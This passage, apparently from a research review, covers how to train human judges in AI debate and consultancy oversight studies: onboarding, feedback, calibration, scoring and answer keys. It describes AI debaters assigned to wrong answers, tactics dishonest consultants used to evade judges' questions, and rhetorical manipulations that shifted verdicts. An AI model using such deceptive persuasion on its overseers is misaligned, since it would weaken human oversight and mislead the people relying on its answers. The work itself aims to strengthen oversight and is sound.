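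4. A new participant tries a few cases alone, reads the card about the model, and then works through one case from each region with the model's answer in view.
5. After each case, the participant learns whether they and the model were right. They then see the description of the region, advice on whether to use the model there, and more examples.
6. At the end, the participant repeats the lessons they got wrong.

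In the earlier 2021 experiment, participants had to describe the regions themselves. Mozannar and colleagues built an artificial model that was always right on some topics and always wrong on others, and taught 50 people about it with nine examples. Only 25 drew the right lessons. Others wrote rules that were too broad, such as that the AI was good at questions about people, when it was actually good at questions about musicians.

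Those who found the right lessons scored 62.8 on a measure of how closely their answers matched the correct ones, and the rest scored 53.5. The teaching may not have caused this gap, since attentive people probably write better lessons and answer more questions correctly. As a group, the trained participants scored about the same as 50 untrained people (58.2 against 57.6), but the untrained people had an advantage because they could see the model's answer before deciding whether to use it.

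Ready-made descriptions worked better, at least on one task. In the 2023 study, people looking for traffic lights in blurred photographs with a model's help were right 77.2% of the time without onboarding and 82.6% with it, with about 50 people in each group. A simpler course, which gave feedback but no descriptions and used regions from a different algorithm, reached 80.4%. That was not significantly better than no onboarding, but it was also too close to 82.6% to show that the descriptions caused the improvement.

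On multiple-choice exam questions, onboarding had no effect (75.0% without it and 74.4% with it). The researchers suggest that the model's written explanations already showed when it was unsure, and that it so outperformed people on these questions that there was little left to teach. Everyone in both experiments had read the card, so the results show only what the lessons added to it.

In a debate study, the regions could be kinds of question. Parrish and colleagues noticed that some of their questions had a plainly false answer, which its defender could support only by lying or by taking facts out of context. On other questions, such as those about a story's mood, the two sides were more evenly matched. A lesson could warn judges to be less confident about questions of mood, but it would partly teach them the question set.

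The method also needs many cases with known answers and a model that stays the same. Even then, the advice can go out of date as people change. As raters in the study by Jain and colleagues improved with practice, the most helpful form of AI assistance stopped helping, and forms that pushed them towards a verdict began to do harm. Region lessons are therefore most useful for overseers who will work with one familiar system, and someone should check regularly that the advice still holds.

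### When instructions reveal the hoped-for result

Judges look for clues about what researchers want, mainly in the instructions. Psychologists call these clues demand characteristics. The freelancers who avoided abstaining, for example, mistakenly thought the researchers wanted them to pick an answer. An introduction that describes debate as a promising way to find the truth would suggest that the researchers want debate to succeed, which may well be true, and judges might then try harder in debates than in consultancies.

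The words used to describe the AI can have the same effect. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) compared employees of the retailer Gap Inc. who were trained to treat an AI as a "thought partner" with others who received standard technical training. In an oversight study, calling the AI a "partner" would invite trust, and calling it an "adversary" would invite suspicion. The two groups also followed different procedures in an earlier task that day, so the design cannot fully separate the effects of the training and the earlier task. Debate and consultancy judges should therefore have onboarding of the same length and tone, or the comparison between them will include the difference in training.

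Warnings need particular care because the harm they do may not show up in a study's overall accuracy. Suppose judges accept 80% of a consultant's correct answers and reject 60% of its wrong ones. After a warning that consultants often lie, they accept only 65% of correct answers but reject 75% of wrong ones. If half the answers are wrong, accuracy is 70% with or without the warning, so the warning looks harmless. With a model that is right 90% of the time, it would reduce accuracy from 78% to 66%.

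Before the study, researchers can test whether the instructions hint at the expected result by showing them to people who won't take part and asking which protocol they think is supposed to win. If most give the same answer, the instructions need rewriting. A stronger test is to randomly assign judges either neutral instructions or a version that openly favours debate. If debate's advantage is much larger with the second version, judges are responding to the researchers' expectations, and even subtle hints in the neutral version could matter.

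### A sample script

This one-hour script is for paid judges who will work through many hidden-passage debates between AI systems. It would also suit consultancy with small changes to the second row.

| Minutes | What happens | What the judge hears or reads |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | Welcome and consent | "You will read arguments about short stories and decide which of two answers is correct. We want to learn how people make these decisions." |
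| 3–12 | A recording explains the rules, and a summary stays on the screen from then on | "Two AI debaters have read a story that you can't see. One defends the correct answer and the other defends a wrong one. Both are trying to convince you. We choose their sides at random each time. Green quotations match the story word for word, but they can still mislead. Yellow ones do not match it." |
| 12–22 | Two worked cases about magazine articles, one in which the honest debater quotes more and one in which the dishonest debater does | "This quotation is real, but it describes a different person. That is why it doesn't support the answer." |
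| 22–27 | Five comprehension questions, with one more try at each in new words | "Can a green quotation support a wrong answer?" "If you are 70% sure in ten cases, how many should you expect to get right?" |
| 27–45 | A first case, then a replay with a supervisor | "Tell me what you were doing here. I can help with the screen and the rules, but I can't comment on the arguments." |
| 45–56 | A second case without help | "Please work as you would in the study. It is fine to be unsure, and low confidence will never cost you your place." |
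| 56–60 | The supervisor checks for procedural mistakes and ignores the verdict | "You're ready to start," or "Let's go over the confidence scale and try one more case." |

An hour of preparation is too long for newcomers who will judge a single debate. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, participants read the rules in about three minutes, answered three questions and tried one short practice case before judging their main debate. The whole session was expected to take 15 minutes.

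## Practice items and when to reveal the correct answer

Once judges know the rules, they can start on practice items, which are training cases that researchers leave out of the results. Researchers have to decide whether to tell judges the correct answers to these items, and whether to keep giving answers once the real study begins. Judges who learn the answers can correct their mistakes. But future overseers may have nobody to tell them the answers, so a study that reveals them may make oversight look easier than it will be.

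### What the two main studies did

Michael and colleagues showed everyone the correct answer at the end of every session, so that judges could adjust their strategy quickly. Judges then filled in a form about why they had been right or wrong and how sound their reasoning had been. The researchers also ranked judges on a leaderboard by average score, although everyone earned the same hourly wage.

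Khan and colleagues gave no feedback after initial training, in order "to reduce learning effects". Their judges still had plenty of practice, giving 2,362 verdicts in seven smaller experiments before the main test, or about 110 each if the 21 judges shared them equally. They apparently didn't find out which verdicts were right. Withholding the answers would have reduced their learning, but they could still have learned from the cases themselves, for example when a rebuttal exposed a misleading quotation.

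A study with continuous feedback measures judges' accuracy while they are being corrected, so it can't show how accurate the same judges would be if no one told them the correct answers. The average also mixes early verdicts with later ones, made when the judges were better informed.

When feedback stops after training, the results apply to judges who have to rely on what they already know, which is probably how most overseers will work. Comparisons between protocols are also more reliable, because judges change less during the test. But bad habits that remain after training go uncorrected, so the study may underestimate what judges could do with regular feedback. In both studies, debate came out about ten points ahead of consultancy, so the gap probably doesn't depend mainly on the feedback policy.

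### Outcome feedback and strategy feedback

Outcome feedback shows a judge only whether the verdict was right, while strategy feedback explains why a verdict went wrong and what to do differently.

It is hard for judges to learn from outcomes alone, because a verdict can be wrong for many reasons and a judge who is told only that it was wrong has to guess which habit to change. Michael and colleagues reviewed the wrong verdicts in human debates and found that the judge had followed a false intuition in 29%, stopped after a single round in 25%, and misread the question in 17%. Some verdicts had more than one cause.

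A useful rule for judging debates will sometimes give the wrong verdict. Psychologists study this problem through multiple-cue probability learning, in which people predict an event from cues that are only sometimes right. *The Effect of Different Types of Feedback in Multiple-Cue Probability Learning* (Castellan, 1972) used a simple version in which each cue and event had two possible values. Debate judges face a harder version. If the debater who quotes more is honest in 60% of cases, a judge who always sides with that debater will be wrong in the other 40%, and might drop a useful rule after an unlucky week. It takes about 100 cases to reliably distinguish 60% accuracy from a coin flip, and a debate contains many such cues at once.

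Researchers can save judges this work by telling them what the whole set of cases shows. A 1989 review by Balzer, Doherty and O'Connor divided this kind of feedback into three parts, as Balzer, Sulsky and colleagues describe in *Task information, cognitive information, or functional validity information*. Task information is about the cues, for example that the debater who quotes more is honest 60% of the time. Cognitive information is about the judge's own habits, such as siding with that debater in 18 cases out of 20. Functional validity information is about how the judge's verdicts relate to the truth, for example that verdicts given at 90% confidence are right only 75% of the time.

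*Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination* (Stone and Opel, 2000) found that these kinds of feedback improve different skills. In the experiment, 84 students who knew little about art judged 100 slides of artworks, half hard and half easy, giving the probability that each work came from the later of two periods. They judged another 100 after about 45 minutes of training or an unrelated task.

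One group received performance feedback. Each student saw a graph of their own confidence against their accuracy, and an experimenter spent a few minutes explaining it and suggesting how to improve, mainly by avoiding extreme probabilities. Another group had a half-hour lecture on how to recognise each period, followed by a quiz. A third group had no training.

| Hard slides | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Overconfidence before | Overconfidence after |
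|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance feedback | 56% | 58% | 19 points | 11 points |
| Lecture on the periods | 57% | 71% | 18 points | 18 points |
| No training | 58% | 60% | 19 points | 17 points |

The lecture made students much better at recognising the art and the graph didn't, but only the graph made them less overconfident. On the easy slides, the lecture raised overconfidence from 4 points to 11, perhaps because students overestimated how much they had learned. Judges who learn the signs of a misleading argument might similarly catch more bad arguments but become too sure that they have caught them all. Researchers should therefore train calibration separately from discrimination, which is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. No group had both kinds of training, so the experiment doesn't show whether they work as well together.

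### Calibration training

People need this training because they are usually too confident. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) report in *Reasons for Confidence* that untrained people are right only about 75% of the time when they say they are 90% sure, and about 80% of the time when they say they are certain.

*Training for calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) is the best-known attempt to fix this. In each of 11 sessions, participants answered 200 general knowledge questions with two possible answers and gave a probability for every choice. They then received a graph of their calibration and several summary scores, which they discussed with an experimenter for five to ten minutes. Their calibration clearly improved, but nearly all of the improvement followed the first round of feedback. A second experiment with three sessions produced the same pattern. About a third of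 the participants seemed to need no training on some of the tasks.

This is encouraging for oversight studies, because most of them could fit in one long session of quick questions. But the skill transferred only modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. It might well not transfer to debates, because people answering a trivia question rely on their memory, whereas a debate judge's confidence depends on two experts who are each trying to raise or lower it. Researchers should check judges' calibration again on practice debates before relying on it.

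The practice debates should also be about as hard as the real ones. People tend to be overconfident on questions they get right 50–70% of the time and underconfident on questions they get right 80–100% of the time, which psychologists call the hard–easy effect. If practice debates are so easy that judges are nearly always right, the feedback will encourage them to be more confident, and they may stay that confident in harder cases. Advice based on hard cases can also make people underconfident on easier ones. Stone and Opel found that performance feedback turned a slight overconfidence on the easy slides (4 points) into a slight underconfidence (2 points), apparently because the students had learned to lower all their probabilities instead of learning when to lower them.

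The hard–easy effect may also explain why the judges in Khan and colleagues' study were underconfident in debates. They were right 88% of the time, which is well within the range where people usually underestimate themselves, and they had no later feedback to correct this.

### Experience without instruction

Forecasting tournaments suggest that people can see many results and still not improve. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, analysed four tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community, extending an earlier analysis of the first two by Mellers and colleagues (2014). Their team, the Good Judgment Project, was one of five competing university-based teams. Its volunteers gave probabilities for political and economic events, such as Russia testing an intercontinental missile by a certain date. The researchers randomly assigned some volunteers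 to training that took less than an hour. It covered how often similar events had happened before, how to average independent evidence, when to update a forecast, and common biases.

The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the stated probabilities and what happened, so a lower score is better. Trained forecasters scored 6% to 12% better than untrained ones, depending on the year.

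A year of experience had no such effect. In the second tournament, untrained forecasters who had taken part the year before averaged 0.39, the same as untrained newcomers. In the third, the returning group did slightly worse (0.36 against 0.33). All these people could see their scores and rank, but nobody had told them how to use this feedback. Chang and colleagues consider feedback necessary for improvement but unlikely to be enough.

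This evidence is limited because people chose whether to return, and those who did may have differed from the newcomers in other ways. Forecasters also often wait weeks or months for a result, by which time they may have forgotten their reasoning, whereas judges in a debate study can see the answer immediately. Forecasters who revised their predictions more often on each question did better, but this could be because concentrated practice helped them or because diligent people make better forecasts.

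Judges would probably learn more by spending more time on each practice item. Twenty debates in which a judge finds out what they missed are likely to teach more than forty in which they see only "right" or "wrong". The debater who defended the correct answer has read the story, so a short comment from them could tell the judge which evidence they overlooked. Michael and colleagues asked debaters to rate the soundness of the judge's reasoning after every session. They also held group sessions where judges discussed cases that had gone wrong and shared tactics. Because their judges received strategy feedback as well as answers, their results can't show how much the answers alone would have taught.

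### What a score teaches

Judges can also learn from their scores. Michael and colleagues used a logarithmic scoring rule that deducted 0.05 for each extra round. Under this rule, judges score best in the long run by reporting their true confidence, but a judge may need many cases to notice this.

The table shows what happens when a judge who is right 90% of the time always reports the same confidence. It leaves out the penalty for extra rounds.

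| Stated confidence | Score when right | Score when wrong | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | −0.32 | −2.32 | −0.52 |
| 90% | −0.15 | −3.32 | −0.47 |
| 99% | −0.01 | −6.64 | −0.68 |

The averages for 90% and 99% come from these sums:

0.9 × (−0.152) + 0.1 × (−3.322) = −0.47

0.9 × (−0.014) + 0.1 × (−6.644) = −0.68

Judges get the best average score by reporting their true confidence. A judge who is right 90% of the time but claims 99% loses an average of 0.21 per case, about as much as they would lose by using four extra rounds. Yet claiming 99% gives a better score every time the verdict is right. This judge has a 35% chance of getting ten cases in a row right, and throughout that run overconfidence will improve their score. They will not see the penalty until their first mistake, which may not happen before the study ends.

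Researchers can explain the scoring rule before judges make a mistake. Michael and colleagues' interface showed judges the score they would get if each answer were correct, before they committed to a judgment. Khan and colleagues allowed only confidences between 5% and 95%, which would keep scores under a rule like this one from falling below −4.32.

The judges at New York University stayed overconfident even with the display and the correct answer after every case. In human debates, they were right 88% of the time when they claimed to be at least 95% sure. In human consultancies, their average score was −1.24, worse than the −1 they would have got by always saying 50%. Sessions lasted four rounds on average, so the penalty for extra rounds accounts for at most 0.20 of this. Without the penalty, they would still have averaged −1.04 or lower, compared with −0.83 for a judge with the same 74%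 accuracy who always said 74%.

The penalty for extra rounds was also meant to teach judges when to stop. The researchers set it at 0.05 so that a judge who was 90% sure would gain from another round even if it raised their confidence by only two points. Judges still often stopped too early, and the researchers suspect this was because another round took time and effort that the formula left out.

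Practice items are a better way to teach judges what they lose by ending a debate early. When a judge stops a practice debate early, the researchers can let the AI debaters continue and then show the judge the next round, including the rebuttal they would have missed. This works without an answer key, so an organisation could use it to train overseers on questions that nobody can answer yet.

### Why twenty items are not enough

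Suppose that a judge's true accuracy is 80%. The standard error, which is the typical distance between a measured score and the true one, depends on the number of items:

standard error = √(0.8 × 0.2 / *n*)

With 20 items, the score of a judge who is right 80% of the time has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. The judge could easily get 14 right one week and 18 the next without having changed. Improvement is even harder to detect. If a judge's accuracy really rises from 70% to 80% and researchers measure each level with 20 items, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 14 points, which is larger than the improvement.

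Judges face the same problem when they try to learn from their own results. Michael and colleagues collected 413 sessions, about 22 per participant, spread over up to seven months and four kinds of session. Few judges could have learned from so few sessions which of their habits were good. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave people 200 questions per session, which reduces the standard error at 80% accuracy to about 3 percentage points. This may be one reason a single round of feedback taught their participants so much.

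Measuring calibration takes even more items than measuring accuracy, because each level of confidence requires its own sample. A judge might say 90% in only five of 20 practice debates. A perfectly calibrated judge would get all five right 59% of the time and could wrongly conclude that 90% was too low.

Judging 200 debates for practice would take too long, but researchers have faster options. They can train judges' calibration on quick factual questions and use debates only to check whether it transfers. They can also have judges read finished transcripts, which takes less time than questioning the debaters live. Khan and colleagues found that judges were equally accurate either way, so reading transcripts may also be good practice for interactive debates, although it can't teach judges how to ask questions.

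Researchers can also pool the results. If 20 judges each complete 20 practice debates, the researchers have 400 verdicts and can tell the panel, for example, that its verdicts at 90% confidence were right 78% of the time. This figure is much more reliable than any one judge's, although if the judges all read the same debates, it is less precise than a figure from 400 independent verdicts. But judges differ, and if a third of the panel is already well calibrated, general advice to be less confident will make their calibration worse.

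Feedback about how judges behave needs fewer practice items than feedback about their accuracy. If a judge stopped after one round in 12 of 20 debates, a supervisor can be fairly sure that this is a habit, whatever the verdicts were. When there are few practice items, commenting on how judges worked is therefore better than commenting on how many items they got right.

### When the answer key is wrong

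Feedback on practice items is only as accurate as the answer key. After each session, Michael and colleagues asked the debaters, who had read the whole story, whether the official answer was correct. The debaters rated it arguable 10% of the time and more or less wrong another 3%. Counting each arguable answer as half right, the researchers estimated that even a perfect judge would agree with the key only about 92.5% of the time. The limit may be higher, because people can sometimes guess which answer the question writer intended even when they think it is wrong.

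The researchers had kept only the questions for which every annotator with unlimited time had chosen the answer in the key. Khan and colleagues also required all these annotators to agree that the question was answerable and unambiguous, and then read every question themselves. Neither filter guarantees a correct key, because several people can make the same mistake.

Wrong answer keys mostly add noise to a study's results, usually lowering the measured accuracy of every protocol, probably by similar amounts. They do more harm in practice items, because judges change their behaviour in response. Suppose a judge correctly follows a well-supported argument, says 95%, and is then told that the other answer is correct. The judge may decide that careful quotation is a trick, or that high confidence is always a mistake. Judges who reason well are especially likely to be misled this way, because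 a careless judge would have agreed with the faulty key about half the time.

A faulty answer key can also make good calibration look bad. When judges claimed to be at least 95% sure and were right 88% of the time, errors in the key may have caused part of the gap. That part is hard to estimate because judges were probably less confident on the arguable questions to begin with. But researchers who show judges such figures and tell them to lower their confidence may be training them to be less sure of correct answers.

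Practice items are worth checking more thoroughly than test items because there are fewer of them and each one affects everything the judge does afterwards. Two people who have read the source should independently agree with the answer key and be able to point to the passage that settles the question. Judges should also be able to challenge an answer. If the researchers accept the challenge, they should tell everyone who judged that item, since all of them may have drawn the wrong conclusion.

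### Other costs of revealing answers

Kluger and DeNisi (1996), in *The effects of feedback interventions on performance*, combined 607 measured effects of feedback from earlier research on many kinds of task. Feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations on average, a moderate gain, but lowered it in more than a third of cases. Kluger and DeNisi tentatively propose that feedback becomes less effective as it draws people's attention away from the task and towards themselves.

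If that is right, leaderboards are a riskier way to give feedback than private comments on particular cases. A judge in last place may think about their reputation instead of the argument they missed. The ranking may also be unreliable, because over 20 cases a single mistake at 99% confidence lowers a judge's average score by 0.33, which is more than the difference between the average scores for human debate (−0.89) and AI debate (−1.20).

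Revealing answers also uses up questions, because a judge who has seen the answer can't judge the same question afresh. Khan and colleagues never reused a story with the same judges, so they had only 200 suitable questions. Their seven preliminary experiments used 144 of these before the main test, which needed 47. Researchers should set the test questions aside first and build the practice set from the rest.

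A judge who learns an answer can also pass it on to others who have yet to judge that question. Michael and colleagues discussed a story in their group sessions only when every participant had finished with it. This is easy to arrange with 19 people at one university, but harder with crowdworkers who may share answers online.

Finally, answers reveal how often each kind of expert is right, and judges can use that knowledge in place of weighing the arguments.

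### Choosing a schedule

Researchers can choose among four schedules, and the right one depends mainly on what the eventual overseers will be able to find out.

| When judges learn the answers | Whom the results describe | Best use |
|---|---|---|
| Never | People who have not learned whether any verdict was right | Studies of newcomers who judge one or two cases |
| During practice only | Trained judges who work without an answer key | Most studies of future overseers, and most comparisons between protocols |
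| After the study ends | The same judges as without feedback, until the answers arrive | Panels that will return for another study |
| After every case | Judges who keep correcting their mistakes | Studies of long-run accuracy, and of jobs in which the truth soon comes out |

Giving no answers is simple and protects the questions. It suits a study of members of the public who rate a chatbot's replies, because they rarely find out whether they were right. It is a poor choice for judges who will work through dozens of cases, because some will misunderstand the confidence scale or trust the wrong cues from the beginning, and nothing will correct them. Writing down reasons for and against each answer, as Koriat and colleagues had people do, can reduce overconfidence somewhat even without an answer key.

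The best default is to give judges feedback only during practice. Any organisation that trains overseers can use old cases with known answers, even if the new cases have none. Researchers should decide in advance when practice will end and keep to that decision. If they extend practice until judges do well, they will sometimes stop just after a lucky run and overestimate how much the judges have learned.

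Delayed feedback does not affect the results, because judges receive it only after their last verdict. Researchers can also combine it with feedback during practice. Delayed feedback is fair to judges, who usually want to know how they did, and it lets researchers ask about mistakes while the transcripts are still available. If the same judges return for a later study, researchers need to count what they learned from the first one as training.

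Continuous feedback makes sense in a study when real overseers would also find out whether they were right. Someone who approves an AI system's code may see within days whether it works. But this feedback is often one-sided, because an overseer who rejects good code will probably never find out. Over time, this could make overseers too suspicious. If the worst faults stay hidden, overseers could instead become too trusting. A study that reveals every answer doesn't reproduce either problem. To imitate the job more closely, researchers could reveal the answer only when the judge accepts the AI's work, and only for the faults that would show up in use.

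An organisation could also pay experts to check a random tenth of its overseers' verdicts. The sample should be random because checking only the verdicts that overseers were unsure about would miss their confident mistakes. An overseer who judges 50 cases would receive only about five correct answers, far too few to learn from without explanations. The experts should therefore explain each mistake to the whole team.

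When it is unclear which schedule fits, researchers can test how much the feedback matters. They give all judges the same practice, then randomly assign half to see the correct answer after every case and half to see no answers. Both groups then judge a final set of new cases without feedback. If the first group does better on this final set, it has learned something it can use without an answer key. If it did better only while it was seeing the answers, an overseer without an answer key should not expect the same accuracy.

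## Teaching judges to recognise misleading arguments

Practice with correct answers leaves judges to work out for themselves how a dishonest expert misled them. Researchers could save them some of that work by teaching them the warning signs of a misleading argument, or questions that a dishonest expert will struggle to answer. Either lesson could make judges suspicious of honest experts too.

### Questions for a dishonest expert

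The judges at New York University worked out several such questions in their group sessions. By the time these sessions became regular, everyone was used to judging human debates, so most of the discussion was about consultancy and GPT-4. Judges did need help with consultancy, since Michael and colleagues found that dishonest human consultants fooled them 40% of the time. In 52% of the wrong verdicts on human consultancies, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, evidence that an opponent can supply in a debate.

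The group recommended asking a consultant for evidence against the other answer, rather than the more obvious question of what evidence supports it. A dishonest consultant can reply that there is no supporting evidence, and a judge who can't see the story has no way to check. Suppose the question is why a pilot turned back, and the consultant says she was afraid when in fact she had secret orders. If the judge asks whether the story mentions any orders, the consultant can easily say no. It is harder to answer "Which passage rules out orders?", because the consultant has to find a real quotation that seems to contradict the truth. An honest consultant may also fail to find such a passage, since stories rarely rule out every wrong answer, so a missing passage is only weak evidence of a lie.

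Another tactic was to ask for the text around a quotation. A consultant might quote the pilot saying "I was terrified" and leave out the next line, in which she admits that this was her cover story. Judges asked for longer versions of particular quotations and for long extracts from the beginning and end of the story. Sometimes they asked for parts the consultant had not mentioned, even choosing them at random. The consultant could not control which passages they requested. Judges then asked the consultant to explain the new text. A dishonest consultant has to fit each new passage to a false answer and may contradict an earlier claim, whereas an honest one only has to describe the story.

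Judges could also ask the consultant to respond to the rival story. The judge describes how the pilot might have received secret orders and asks what is wrong with that account, instead of asking whether she was afraid. The consultant, whether honest or dishonest, then tries harder to find evidence against that account. This gives the judge more to check, and a dishonest consultant can no longer talk only about fear.

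Dishonest consultants were learning in the same sessions. The group advised them to deny that contrary evidence existed, or to appear cooperative if the judge grew suspicious. It also warned judges not to trust a consultant just for engaging with them. Nobody tested the tactics individually, so it is unclear how much each helped.

Some of the advice worked only because of weaknesses in GPT-4. When judges asked it about the other answer, its replies often revealed its dishonesty, as they did when judges asked for a summary of the whole story. The group attributed this to the model's training, presumably because its developers had rewarded it for being helpful and honest. A model trained to win would probably stick to its assigned answer. Judges who expect a dishonest model to contradict itself might then mistake its consistency for honesty.

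Asking GPT-4 for surrounding text was useful partly because it kept repeating itself. In its consultancies, 26% of the quoted text repeated earlier quotes, compared with 2% for human consultants. But neither this tactic nor confronting the model with a rival story depends on the model deceiving badly, so both should keep some of their value with better models as long as software can check the quotations.

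Research on lying gives some support to this emphasis on questions. *Why do lie-catchers fail?*, a meta-analysis of how people judge lies, found that people rarely rely on the wrong signs, but that the signs themselves are weak. It concluded that making liars and truth-tellers behave more differently improves lie detection more readily than teaching people what to look for. A good question to a consultant draws out such differences. But judges who read finished transcripts can't ask questions, so they have to notice misleading arguments unaided.

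### How rhetoric moves judges

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (October 2026), Liu and colleagues tested how well untrained people cope with misleading rhetoric. Each of 369 people read one debate about a detective story and decided which of two suspects was guilty. AI debaters argued for each suspect over six speeches, with each side presenting some facts, making its case and then rebutting the other.

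The 68 debates covered four stories. Each story had one plain debate and 16 in which one side used a manipulation. The side using it was right in half of these, so the researchers could tell whether judges were persuaded by the rhetoric or by the truth.

| Manipulation | What the debater did | Shift towards that debater |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Built its later speeches around facts from its opening | 9.2 points |
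| Fallacies | Used faulty reasoning, such as a false choice between two options | 7.1 points |
| Jargon | Used legal or forensic terms that added nothing | 7.2 points |
| Verbosity | Used more words and detail than the argument needed | 11.1 points |

Overall, the manipulations shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). With only about 75 people for each manipulation, none of the four individual shifts was statistically significant, so their order in the table means little.

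Manipulation also seems to have helped the second speaker a great deal and the first speaker not at all. Judges chose the first speaker 66.9% of the time when that speaker was manipulative, 49.7% when the second speaker was, and 70.8% in the plain debates. The 8.6-point average is half the difference between the first two figures. Only 72 people judged plain debates, so the apparent difference between speakers could be due to chance.

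The 8.6-point effect may overstate the danger for two reasons. First, the researchers rewrote only one side's speeches, so the opponent couldn't object to a new fallacy or complain about padding, and debate is supposed to work through such replies. Second, they kept only manipulations that had swayed at least one of six AI judges and pushed none of them the other way. On the other hand, the manipulations were not tailored to individual judges, and a model trained on human verdicts might find more effective ones.

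Judges who noticed the manipulation were no more accurate than those who did not. After the verdict, 55% of those who had read a manipulated debate said they had noticed biased argument, but so did 49% of those who had read a plain one. The 88 people who correctly identified the manipulated side had chosen it less often than the others (48% compared with 63%), but they named the right culprit about as often (52% compared with 51%). The manipulated side was right half the time, so judges who turned against it avoided some wrong verdicts and lost about as many correct ones. Some may also have called a side biased because they had already decided against it.

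Experience did not seem to help either. People who said they had judged or taken part in debates were no more accurate than others, and those who knew detective stories well did worse than those who didn't (42% against 58%). People who said they were more familiar with the manipulative technique had the same odds of siding with the debater who used it as people who were less familiar (odds ratio 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.87 to 1.14).

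That interval looks narrow because it appears to describe a single step on a seven-point scale. Over all six steps, it would stretch from about 0.43 to 2.2. If people at the bottom of the scale followed the manipulative debater 60% of the time, those at the top might do so between 39% and 77% of the time. Familiarity could still help or harm judges by a fairly large amount.

These results don't show whether training works, because the researchers did not compare a trained group with an untrained one. Everyone had the same practice debate, with feedback on how to weigh the two sides. A trial of training would have to assign the lessons at random. Participants also rated their own familiarity with rhetoric, after giving their verdict, and those who claimed to know a lot may mainly be confident. Even people who recognise the name of a fallacy may not have practised finding it in arguments.

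The judges' explanations offer one idea for what to teach. Those who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for everyone else. The gap was wider in a story about a stolen necklace (85% against 25%), because heel marks pointed to the thief. But in a story about a missing quarterback, judges who relied on physical evidence did worse than the rest (63% against 76%). Advising judges to follow the physical evidence would therefore suit only some mysteries. It would probably be better, whatever the mystery, to teach them to ask what each piece of evidence would look like if the other suspect were guilty.

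### Better judgment or more suspicion

A lesson about misleading arguments can improve discrimination, the ability to tell true cases from false ones, or it can make judges reject more cases of both kinds, as a warning that consultants often lie would. Researchers could distinguish these effects by again using consultants who are wrong half the time and measuring how often judges reject true and false cases before and after training.

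| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| False cases rejected | 60% | 75% |
| True cases rejected | 15% | 30% |
| Accuracy | 72.5% | 72.5% |
| Sensitivity index, d′ | 1.29 | 1.20 |

If the researchers tested only false cases, they would report a gain of 15 points, although accuracy has not changed.

The sensitivity index, d′ (pronounced "d prime"), measures discrimination separately from suspicion:

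d′ = z(false cases rejected) − z(true cases rejected)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 50% becomes 0, higher rates become positive and lower rates negative. In the example:

Before: 0.253 − (−1.036) = 1.29

After: 0.674 − (−0.524) = 1.20

A judge who can't tell true from false scores 0. The training did not raise the score, which fell from 1.29 to 1.20. That drop is too small to matter much, and a real study could easily produce it by chance.

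The index comes from signal detection theory, which *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) explains using news stories. A reader finds each story more or less believable and accepts those above some cut-off. True stories seem more believable than false ones on average, but the two groups overlap. Good training reduces the overlap, whereas training that only warns the reader raises the cut-off, so the reader rejects more true stories as well as more false ones.

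Making judges more suspicious is sometimes useful. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong. After the training in the table, judges would catch 15 more of the wrong answers but reject 135 more of the correct ones. That is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer is more than nine times as bad as rejecting a correct one, which might well be true of code that controls a power station. But researchers could probably get the same result in a minute by telling judges to demand more evidence, so a training course should do better.

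In a debate, one side is always right, so a judge who distrusts both debaters can't reject both, and the distrust will appear as low confidence instead. Judges can also become suspicious of a style, for example by voting against whichever debater speaks longer. To detect this, researchers need to compare how often judges reject the longer speaker when that speaker is right with how often they do so when that speaker is wrong.

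When judges give probabilities instead of verdicts, researchers can use a better measure than d′. They pair every true case with every false case and calculate the percentage of pairs in which the judge gave the true case the higher probability, counting ties as half. A judge who is guessing scores 50% and a perfect judge scores 100%, however trusting they are in general. This is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, a standard tool of signal detection theory. Higham and two co-authors recommend it over the usual method of comparing average ratings for true and false items because, with that method, a change in how people use the rating scale can look like better judgment.

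### Training people to detect lies

For decades, psychologists have trained people to spot liars, with modest results. In a typical experiment, one group has a lesson and another doesn't, then both judge about 20 statements, usually on video. *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?* (Hauch, Sporer and colleagues, 2016) combined 30 such studies with 3,614 participants, mostly students. Training improved accuracy by 0.33 standard deviations, or about four percentage points if judges' scores over 20 statements vary only as much as chance would produce. Untrained people judge only about 54% of statements correctly.

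An earlier review of 16 published studies reported a larger effect of 0.50. Hauch and colleagues found 13 studies that it had missed, in which training made no significant difference. Effects were also smaller in unpublished studies than in published ones, so the true benefit may be smaller still.

Eleven of the studies reported results for lies and true statements separately. Training improved people's accuracy on lies by 0.42 standard deviations but on true statements by only 0.06, which is consistent with no improvement. This differs from the example above, where judges became much worse at accepting true cases. On average, trained people caught more lies without rejecting many more true statements, so they seem to have learned something. But the results for true statements varied widely, and in three studies people became significantly worse at recognising them.

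The signs people were taught to look for made a large difference. Courses that taught signs of truth raised accuracy on true statements by 0.78 standard deviations, while courses that taught signs of lying had no effect on it. Part of that gain may reflect a change in trust. Hauch and colleagues describe an experiment by Masip and colleagues (2009) that deliberately taught worthless signs. People taught worthless signs of lying called more statements lies, and people taught worthless signs of truth believed more of them. If lessons with no valid content can shift verdicts, a course for judges should teach the signs of sound arguments as well as those of misleading ones.

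Training on what people say improved accuracy by 0.65 standard deviations, compared with 0.28 for training on gestures or tone of voice and 0.19 for telling people whether they were right. *A test of the micro-expressions training tool*, by Jordan, Brimbal and colleagues, for example, randomly assigned 90 people to a popular form of training on fleeting facial expressions, a sham lesson or no lesson. The training gave no advantage in judging five videos.

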